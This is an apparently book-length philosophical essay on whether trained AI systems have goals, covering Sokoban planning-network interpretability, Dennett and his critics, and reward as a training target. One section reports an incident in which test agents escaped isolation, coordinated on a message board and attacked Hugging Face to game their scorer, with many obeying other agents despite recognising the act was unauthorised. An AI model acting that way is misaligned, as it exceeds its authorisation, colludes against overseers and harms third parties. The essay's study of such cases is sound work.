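In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that learns the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure. Yet it behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves 4.7 per cent more puzzles if researchers make it wait six steps before its first move.

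In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning. They counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to guide its actions.

The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of a network's activity. One probe took the 32 numbers for a square and predicted which way the player would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. For each answer, the probe multiplied the 32 numbers by 32 weights and added the results, then chose the answer with the highest total. A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto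 the square.

The small size of the probes matters because an observer who can choose any interpretation can find beliefs in every deterministic machine, as Biehl and Virgo's trivial interpretations show. A probe with 160 weights has little capacity to compute a plan itself. Probes given the board directly, instead of the network's activity, did much worse.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had extra time before it moved. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well.

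A probe can read information that a network doesn't use. The walker's inputs include the goal square, so a probe could read the goal's position from them even if the network's weights were random. To find out whether the Sokoban network uses its plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. If g stands for the 32 numbers at a square and w_k for the probe's 32 weights for answer k, they replaced g with

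g′ = g + w_k

which pushes the network toward representing answer k at that square. They designed 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

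| Layer changed | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets. The probe weights still did better in every comparison, which is good evidence that the network acts on these representations.

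Bush and colleagues built simple puzzles for this experiment. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on hard puzzles in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), with more mixed results. They scored their probes by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Their probe for box movements scored 86.4, and using it to change the network's activity redirected the box as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Their probe for the player's movements predicted the route fairly well, scoring 72.3, but interventions with it worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases.

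In the failures with boxes, the network often ignored an intervention that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers also counted any of the three other directions as a success, as long as it didn't obviously ruin the puzzle, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent. If they stopped interfering partway through, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Bennett's condition for attributing a goal was that the goal should unite many different ways of behaving. The network fits this condition well, because it can find a new route to the same targets after someone disrupts the old one.

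### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism and found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. Some channels are active on the squares where a box will later move right, others on the squares where it will move down, and so on. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 as path channels, which carry the plan.

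They then erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The difference wasn't just due to the number of channels, since doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share solved by 41.3 per cent.

Interventions on the channels also worked better than the earlier ones with probes. For the player's movements, the success rate rose from at best 20.7 per cent with the earlier probe to 53.2 per cent with the channels. The probes had given some weight to channels that varied with the plan but did not cause the moves. The rate is still fairly low because these channels affect the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box.

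The network builds its plan by first marking short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets. Certain weights then extend these pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can form. Where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one dominates.

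This is a design-stance account because it gives parts of the network a function, which a list of weights doesn't do. It also let the researchers adapt the network, which had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, to a larger puzzle. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network could hold longer paths together and solved a forty-by-forty puzzle.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and that this settles whether such agents exist. Whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as an explicit objective. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to several plans and picks the best, but they had little confidence in that result. The 2025 study found competing paths and likens the strength of a path's activity to a value.

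If this is a value, it leaves out path length, which affected reward in training. The network lost 0.1 points for each step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the strength of a path's activity does not reflect the path's length. The network tends to choose short routes because a short path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. Like the chess program's tendency to move its queen, the preference for short routes is a real pattern in behaviour, but no value inside the network corresponds to it. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes, when an observer who had attributed a desire for short routes to it would have predicted the shorter one.

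The evidence for an internal goal is also weaker than the evidence for an internal plan. Some channels represent where the targets are, but a network that kept boxes away from targets would have to represent that as well. The network moves boxes to the targets because its weights start paths at the targets. Bush and colleagues' interventions changed the route, but an attempt still succeeded only if the boxes reached their targets. Nobody in these experiments found a part of the network they could change to give it a different goal.

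### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for similar representations in gpt-oss-20b, the language model described earlier that made detours toward a useless key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In another test, the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when the grid had no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions.

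To find out what the model represents, they trained classifiers to identify the contents of each square from the model's activity and the square's coordinates. A small neural network was right for up to 75.7 per cent of squares on eleven-by-eleven grids, and a linear probe for 39.1 per cent. They infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But their linear probe could hardly have succeeded, because it adds a score based on the model's activity to a score based on the coordinates. The difference between any two squares' scores is therefore the same for every grid, so the probe can't place the goal in one corner on one grid and in another corner on the next, however the model stores the goal's position.

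The decoded maps were blurry. On average, they placed the player and the goal within two steps of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but they were less reliable about walls. Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with its own decoded map and found that 82.5 per cent were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the decoded one. They interpret many of the mistakes as the result of a false picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The experiments in *Agents and Devices* did not test this kind of explanation.

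The evidence for this interpretation is modest. At every grid size, the real grid predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did. One or two of the four moves are usually optimal, so roughly a quarter to a half of the model's mistakes would also be optimal by chance on a map with the player and the goal in random places. The decoded map's figure of 57.9 per cent is above that range, but it fell to 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like grids.

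A separate decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity, all at once so that it couldn't use earlier guesses to work out later ones. The decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the model reasoned about its move, and 66.5 per cent of the time using activity from afterwards. But activity from before the reasoning was better for predicting the first five moves together. It gave the right sequence 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The decoded maps also became less accurate after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the general layout and toward the next move.

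They also tried to change the model's moves by copying in activity from a run where the player or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this at one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, while doing it at every layer at once always did. The second result is weak evidence about the map, because replacing all the activity for the words that describe a grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. In the Sokoban network, changes to a single layer were enough to redirect the player. The experiments on gpt-oss-20b show that decoders can read a rough map and a short stretch of the plan from its activity, but not that the model uses the particular representations they found.

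### When the observer learns how the system works

On the observer-relative view, a system may stop being an agent for someone who learns to predict it better from its mechanism. The Sokoban network would then be an agent for a person who watches it play, but not for a researcher who can read its path channels. Dennett's answer to the Martians applies to this researcher. She may be able to predict the next push without mentioning goals, but she would still miss something if she never mentioned them, because many other sequences of pushes would have brought the same box to the same target.

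In this case, describing the mechanism also doesn't replace talk of plans. The researchers identified the path channels by comparing their activity with where the boxes and the player later went, and the best short description of a path channel is that it stores part of a plan. Their account explains why the intentional stance works on new puzzles and identifies cases where it fails, such as the one in which the network takes the longer route.

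Other discoveries about a mechanism do undermine an attribution. Block describes a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would reply with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Anyone who knows the rules can see why the program seemed to understand for a few sentences, and can easily type something it will answer foolishly. Attributing understanding to the program had worked only because people typed the sort of thing its rules handled well.

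The lookup table is a harder case for Dennett because it never gives a foolish answer. If predictive success is all it takes to be a believer, he has no reason to deny that a person controlled by a lookup table is a real believer. He could reply that no such person could exist, but small tables do exist and raise the same problem. By his criterion, the walker and the table of its 600 moves have an equal claim to the goal of reaching the square, since attributing that goal predicts both equally well.

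A defender of the internal view would say that the walker's network and the table may still differ in a way that matters. Suppose an engineer wants the system to stop one square to the left of the goal. If the network has units that compare the two squares' columns, she might only need to adjust a few weights. In the table, she would have to find and rewrite the entry for each combination of squares where the best move has changed.

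## The view that a program's goals belong to the people who use it

If an engineer adjusts the walker's weights so that it stops one square short of the goal, a sceptic can say that both the old goal and the new one were the engineer's. The sceptic may accept that we can predict what the program does by assigning it a goal, and even that the program contains plans, but deny that the goal is the program's own.

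Philosophers call a meaning or a goal derived if a thing has it only because of what someone else intends. The word "eggs" on a shopping list refers to eggs because people use it that way, not because of anything in the ink. An original goal doesn't depend on anyone else's intentions. Sceptics about machine agency hold that people have original goals but programs have only derived ones.

### What Jonas and Dretske thought a thermostat lacks

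In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, described machines that correct their own course, such as homing torpedoes, as purposeful. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that they had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas traced real purposes to metabolism. An animal must keep taking in food and rebuilding its body or it will die, so it has something to gain or lose by what it does. A thermostat still exists when it is off, and it loses nothing if the room gets cold.

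Fred Dretske gave a different reason in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He asked why an internal state causes the movements it does. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes the switch that starts the boiler. An engineer connected the strip to the switch because its bending indicates the temperature, so the engineer's reasons explain why the bending starts the boiler. When a rat learns to press a lever whenever a light comes on, nobody connects the light to the pressing for it. A state in its brain indicates the light and comes to cause the pressing because pressing in the light has brought food. Dretske thought that what the state indicates then explains the rat's behaviour. He didn't extend this to inborn reflexes, which an animal has because they helped its ancestors.

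The two arguments lead to different conclusions about the walker. It has no metabolism, and its weights can be stored in a file for years without loss, so by Jonas's standard it has no purposes. But training, rather than an engineer, connected its inputs to its moves. It strengthened the connections that led to the goal square, much as food strengthened the rat's. The engineers chose the reward, but a trainer also chooses what the rat must do to get food. A stronger objection is that the rat already wanted food. On Dretske's account, a desire is the state that makes a result rewarding to an animal, and the walker has no such state, because its reward existed only in the training procedure.

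A philosopher writing in Singularity Hub in November 2026 applied the sceptical view to current AI, arguing that a system's sub-goals mean nothing apart from the aims people set. For example, a booking agent opens an airline's website only because a traveller wants a ticket. Sven Nyholm, whose view List discusses, similarly sees a machine's apparent agency as a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage its actions. List replies that a system may be an agent while it is acting, even if it acts only when prompted, just as a hibernating animal is an agent once it wakes.

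Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose an intermediate category, the "agentic tool". Such a tool can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, but its objectives, constraints and conditions of use still come from the people who design and use it.

### Misleading names and a computer made of goats

Some sceptics think that the vocabulary of AI research makes programs seem more like agents than they are. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to prove, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it carries out some part of understanding.

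Some of the evidence about goals passes this test. Changing the Sokoban network's path channels would still have sent the boxes along a different route if researchers had numbered the channels instead of naming them. A variable called "goal" would fail the test if it had no effect on the program's choices.

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar point in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, for which he built a neural network inside the strategy game. As IBM (2026) describes it, a goat standing on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. When a logic gate fires, the game removes the goats that carried the inputs and places a new one on the output track. De Wynter then described the goats in the language researchers use for AI systems, saying that they "cooperate", pass information and seem "agentic".

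Someone who takes Dennett's view can accept that title. A large enough arrangement of goats could play chess, like his imagined computer in the Game of Life, and an observer could predict its moves from the intentional stance. The goal would belong to the whole arrangement and not to any goat. Saying that a single logic gate "cooperates" doesn't help anyone predict more than they could from the gate's rule, and saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is fails for the same reason. De Wynter's example therefore counts against using the words loosely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong for every system built from simple parts.

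De Wynter also examined hundreds of computer science papers that he had peer-reviewed over two years. He found that 57 per cent assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77 per cent concluded that the models have them. Assuming a trait is a flaw in method when a paper is trying to find out whether models have it. The high rate of positive conclusions could result from that assumption or from models really having some of the traits. Comparing papers that made the assumption with papers that didn't would help to separate these explanations.

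### Dennett's vending machine and survival robot

Dennett replied to the sceptics that all goals and meanings are derived. His argument in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) begins with a vending machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state that its makers would describe as detecting a quarter. If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake.

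Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is the same size and weight as an American quarter. The new owner uses it to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, and it works perfectly. Its internal state now indicates a quarter-balboa, and the machine makes a mistake if an American quarter triggers that state. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what the state is about depends on the job people give the machine.

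The sceptics agree about the vending machine but think people are different. Dennett tried to challenge this distinction with a story about someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century. She will sleep until then in a capsule that needs protection. A fixed building might run out of power or stand in the path of a new road, so she builds a robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and avoids danger. She can't foresee what it will face, so it must work out its own sub-goals, including how to deal with other robots competing for the same supplies.

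By the sceptic's standard, all the robot's goals are derived, because it exists only to keep the sleeper alive. Dennett pointed to the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of animals and people as survival machines that genes have built to preserve themselves. If the robot's origin means its goals aren't its own, then people's goals aren't their own either. Genes have no minds, so tracing human goals back to them doesn't lead to anyone with original intentions. Dennett concluded that no goals are more real than people's, and that derivation is no reason to deny that the robot's are real too.

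### Whether people are to genes as the robot is to the sleeper

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the sleeper wants to stay alive, whereas genes don't want anything. If a derived goal is one that comes from somebody's intentions, human goals are not derived from genes, and the sceptic can say that original goals begin with people or other animals.

But this reply makes whether something has its own goals depend on how it came to exist. Suppose people discovered that a deity had designed the human species to carry out some plan. The sceptic's rule would imply that no human had ever had a goal of their own, even though every choice people had made would be the same. Most people would conclude instead that a designed creature can have its own goals.

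Jonas's argument holds up better against this, because metabolism concerns how a creature exists now, not who made it. Dennett's robot has much of what Jonas asks for, since it must find energy and avoid damage for centuries or be destroyed. Present-day language models are much less like animals in this respect, since a company can stop one for a month and restart it unchanged. Anyone who thinks goals require something at stake could therefore accept the robot as an agent and reject a language model. They would still have to explain why a person who gives her life for a cause is pursuing a goal, when the goal does nothing for her survival.

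The comparison does show that where a goal came from is a separate question from who wants it now. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because it led to children, but people use contraception. Dennett noted that the robot might also go wrong, for example if another robot persuaded it to give up its mission for a different one. The new goal would still result from the sleeper's design, but calling it hers would be misleading, since she would be horrified by it. A calculator's goal can be credited entirely to the user, because every operation serves the person pressing the keys. The view is harder to hold when a system pursues something that no user wants.

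### From useful explanation to real agency

Other sceptics go further and say that an AI system has no goals at all, even derived ones, and that talk of goals is a convenient fiction. List replies that the success of the intentional stance is evidence of real agency. He compares this to physics, where assuming that gravity exists best explains how bodies move, and physicists take this as evidence that it does.

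The comparison with physics is not enough on its own, because an AI system can also be described completely as a computation, whereas no rival theory explains falling bodies without gravity. List adds a test for causes. A state is the difference-making cause of an action if the action would not have happened without that state, and would still have happened in similar circumstances with it. A belief or an intention may pass this test, while a particular pattern of electrical activity usually fails, since slightly different activity would have led to the same action.

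List's standard is also stricter than Dennett's criterion. List would not treat a thermostat or a simple chess computer as choosing between options, because an explanation without agency works just as well for them and is in some ways simpler. But even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that some systems have goals. A sceptic like Nyholm could agree and still say that people are in charge of those systems.

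### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a place where they could leave one another messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

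METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the records. The researchers found that the attackers' main motive was to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal its answers.

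The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also read the records of their work and reject any answer they had reached in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents went to Hugging Face largely because of a false belief.

METR also looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified the reasons each one gave. Most agents gave several. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

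| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

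### Whose goal the attack was

No person asked for the attack, and the agents' reasoning shows they had registered this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The attack served neither the instructions nor the purpose behind them, because OpenAI's researchers wanted to measure how well the agents could hack, and an agent that fooled the scorer would have spoiled the measurement.

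METR's figures only partly support Levine's claim that the attackers got their goal from another agent. Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face after others posted early successes on the board, but only a quarter of the agents in the sample gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. Nearly all the agents in the sample wanted information about the scorer because OpenAI had given them a test to pass. Most seem to have attacked because of the test, though they got the idea from other agents.

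A sceptic can use this to defend the derived view. In a column for Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan argued that the agents were only finding the shortest path to the goal they had been set. That goal does come from people, who wrote the test and trained the model. But the shortest path was to submit the answers the agents already had. An observer has to mention what the agents believed about the scorer to explain why they took a much longer one.

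Some of the agents' behaviour didn't serve their own tasks. METR found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances to get information for the others. One agent still had a great deal of time left when others pressed it to do this. It hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero and agreed. Other agents whose runs were ending passed on their notes, although they could gain nothing by it. If a sub-goal meant nothing apart from the aim a person had set, these agents should have stopped once they could no longer pass the test. Instead, they kept working on a project that had begun as a means to passing it.

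This closely fits Dennett's robot, including the part where another robot talks it out of its mission. It fits the definition of an agentic tool less well. People gave the agents their original objective, as Freire and colleagues require, but the agents did not stay within the constraints people had set.

### Whether the language of goals predicts

The public argument about the incident began on 29 August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The rise and fall of agent civilizations*, an account of it in "plain English" (Patel, 2026). The account describes three successive civilisations of AI agents, each growing from the remains of the last, and calls two important agents Philip and Alexander. The dispute that followed conflated three questions: whether such language predicts what the agents do, whether it implies that they feel anything, and whether it shifts responsibility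 away from OpenAI.

In a reply quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel defended his wording partly by calling the language of intention and collaboration "entirely natural" and arguing that nobody could make sense of the behaviour without it. The second claim is the one that matters, because the fact that the language feels natural is poor evidence. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described it as a story of pursuit and escape. They also describe a theory that evolution has made people too ready to see agents, because mistaking a bush for a predator is far less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush.

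One way to test this view is to retell the incident without mentioning goals. Bender and Inie recommend describing AI systems by what people use them for and by their inputs and outputs. In their style, one could write that OpenAI ran many copies of a model on a hacking test, and that the outputs of about 700 of them included commands that broke into another company's computers. This is accurate and makes OpenAI's role clear, but it doesn't explain why the commands were aimed at Hugging Face, or why so many copies that had been doing other things switched within hours. Saying that the copies were looking for information about the scorer explains both, and it would also have explained many other series of commands that could have got them the same information.

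Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that treating AI agents as broadly human-like helps us predict their behaviour. He accepts that we can also describe them as algorithms that training has disposed to act in certain ways. But he argues that this description needs a new theory for each kind of social behaviour, such as the division into planners and workers, while the human-like description covers them all. He compares the human-like description to saying that Amazon wants something, which can be useful even if no one at Amazon has that desire.

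Most of this evidence comes from explaining the incident after it happened, when it is easy to choose a description that fits. Calling the agents human-like also assumes more than saying they have goals and beliefs. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but that these doubts very rarely limited what they did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. A forecaster who pictured 533 human employees would probably have expected many more to refuse. This supports the warning by Mint's columnist that people who explain AI in human terms will miss what really drives it. The intentional stance needs only the goals and beliefs that fit the system, and these may be unlike a person's.

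### Whether it implies feeling

Patel wrote that agents became giddy with excitement and that many died trying. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that the agents are lines of code that feel nothing and were never alive. The start of his post, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), grants that the agents did unexpectedly bad things but objects to Patel's language. According to Gizmodo, Seth also fears that such language could lead people to believe that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights.

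Seth's objection is strong against words such as "giddy". The agents wrote messages in capitals with exclamation marks, but they learned to write from human text, and a system without feelings could produce the same messages. The word also adds little to a prediction, because an observer can expect an agent to tell the others about a useful discovery without assuming that it is excited.

But Seth also denied that the agents want things or figure things out, and this doesn't follow from their having no feelings. Freire and colleagues explain that psychologists who study how people attribute minds often separate agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. List also separates them, and argues that a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything. Economists, for example, explain what a firm does by its goals without supposing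 that the firm feels anything. Someone who thinks that wanting always involves feeling can reject "want" for the agents, but will need another word for the state that made their next moves predictable.

### Whether it shifts responsibility

Bender and Inie argue that treating a system as an agent hides the people who build and use it. Seth similarly complained that Patel's essay could distract readers from OpenAI's lax containment of the agents. The economist Christian Catalini, also quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that the model "did not want to escape" and told readers to look instead at the race between AI companies, which gives those companies a reason to neglect security.

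Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports as one of its main points that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The company acknowledged that its safeguards had failed and said that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

None of this conflicts with attributing goals to the agents. Commercial pressure may explain why OpenAI contained them badly, while the agents' interest in the scorer explains what they did once they could get out. METR's account supports Catalini on one point, since it describes agents that wanted to pass a test, not to escape.

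A system's goals also don't excuse its owner. If a farmer knows that her dog wants to chase sheep, she is more to blame for leaving the gate open than if she didn't know. The same applies to events shortly before the attack. METR reports that OpenAI paused a number of tests after a surge of activity by its agents caused an outage on 4 July. The company fixed a flaw that had given agents too much access, moved to a new system, which erased the agents' earlier messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again, because they still looked for help when stuck on a task. An engineer who thought about the agents in terms of goals would have had more reason to expect this, and so less excuse for not preventing it.

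List also distinguishes having goals from bearing moral responsibility, which keeps responsibility with people. To be morally responsible, a system must be able to think morally as well as choose and act. Most animals clearly have goals but can't think morally. The agents could write that the attack was wrong. Whether or not that amounts to moral thought, they could still have had a goal, and OpenAI still had a duty to contain them.

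Critics may still be right that people who read a story about Philip and Alexander would blame OpenAI less than people who read the same facts described in terms of safeguards and software. Researchers could test this by giving the two versions to different groups and asking who was at fault.

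## Reward and the goals of a trained policy

Reward is the obvious goal to attribute to a system trained by reinforcement learning, since textbooks describe the method as learning to maximise it. An observer could predict that the walker on the five-by-five grid will do whatever brings the most reward. During training, this works about as well as predicting that the walker will head for the goal square, because the engineers gave reward only there. Someone has to separate the reward from the square to test which prediction is better. The result then depends on whether the observer is predicting the learner, meaning the policy together with the algorithm that keeps updating it, or only the policy that remains when training ends.

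### Two actions and one reward

Suppose that a learner chooses repeatedly between two actions, A and B. Action A always earns a reward of 1 and action B earns nothing. The policy consists of two numbers, called preferences, and it chooses A with probability

π(A) = exp(h_A) / (exp(h_A) + exp(h_B))

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of ½. The learner uses the same update rule as the walker, with a step size of 0.1. When it happens to choose A, the return is 1. The direction that raises log π(A) fastest is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 for h_A and −π(B) = −0.5 for h_B. The new preferences are

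h_A = 0 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05

h_B = 0 + 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05

and the probability of A rises to about 0.525. When the learner chooses B, the return is 0 and nothing changes. After about 50 rewarded choices, the probability of A is about 0.9.

The policy is still just two numbers, and neither records that there was a reward, how large it was or where it came from. A reward of 2 with a step size of 0.05 would have produced the same policy.

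Now suppose the engineers move the reward from A to B. If they have frozen the preferences, the policy keeps choosing A nine times out of ten. If training continues, every rewarded choice of B makes B more probable, and after about 15 of them the two actions are equally probable again. The prediction that the system will come to favor whichever action is rewarded therefore holds only if the system is still learning.

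Even the learner doesn't always behave like something that wants reward. If the engineers remove the reward, every update is zero, so the learner keeps choosing A as often as before, although it has nothing to gain.

### Turner's argument and the replies to it

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that policies trained with policy-gradient methods like the one above generally won't have reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward.

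One of his examples is an AI whose trainer presses a button to deliver reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led the AI to do this, which concern trash and bins. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. Pressing the button would make the AI more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. It might even avoid the button, since an AI that cares about clearing trash could foresee that it would clear less if it came to care about the button instead.

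Turner also answered two arguments for the opposite conclusion. The first is that certain algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. But the proofs require the learner to explore its options thoroughly, and a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects policies for getting reward, so it must produce policies that want reward. But training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who care mainly about that.

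The argument has less force against systems that plan with an explicit record of reward. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps one table of the state it expects after each action and another of the reward it expects in each state. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the sequence with the most expected reward, so it does represent reward and use it to select actions. Yet if someone froze the tables and moved the reward, R-Max would still go to the old location, because it maximises the reward recorded in its table. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* makes the broader claim that a system that plans ahead is generally trying to do something, but not generally trying to maximise the reward signal.

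Another reply concerns the learner. Asking what would earn the most reward is often a good way to predict what a training run will produce. If a coding test accepts answers copied straight into the program, training may well produce a policy that copies them in. Turner can agree, because his claim is about the resulting policy's goals.

The most important reply for current AI is that a capable policy may come to model its own reward. The AI in Turner's example had no computations about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has already learned from text about rewards, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what a grader probably checks and this earns a higher score, training will strengthen that way of reasoning. Such reasoning also works on many kinds of task, whereas a habit of looking for bins helps only with trash-related tasks.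 Turner has since accepted that he overlooked this and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

### A network that goes to the cheese or to the corner

Turner supervised an early study of the goals inside a trained policy. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network of 3.5 million weights that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network received a picture of the maze. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

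Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge at some square, the fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so an observer who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, using the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues.

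The network is more likely to go to cheese that is only a few steps away. A defender of a single goal could explain this by saying that the network values both the cheese and the corner, and goes to whichever is worth the steps needed to reach it. But the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. An efficient traveller would ignore that distance, since it can't walk through walls. The result fits a response triggered by nearby cheese better than it fits a weighing of value against steps.

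Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through it marked the position of the cheese. Each channel holds a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their contents with values from another maze. The network's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

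Setting one number out of 32,768, in a single channel, to 5.5 often sent the network to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track its position.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They recorded a similar difference for the corner. Adding it drew the network toward the top right, while subtracting it had no effect. Applying the two successful changes together produced both effects.

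It is unclear whether these interventions changed the network's goal. Subtracting the cheese recording often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the single-number edit resembles planting a false belief about where the cheese is. An observer could describe either intervention as changing the network's beliefs while leaving its desire for cheese intact.

### Testing whether language models seek reward

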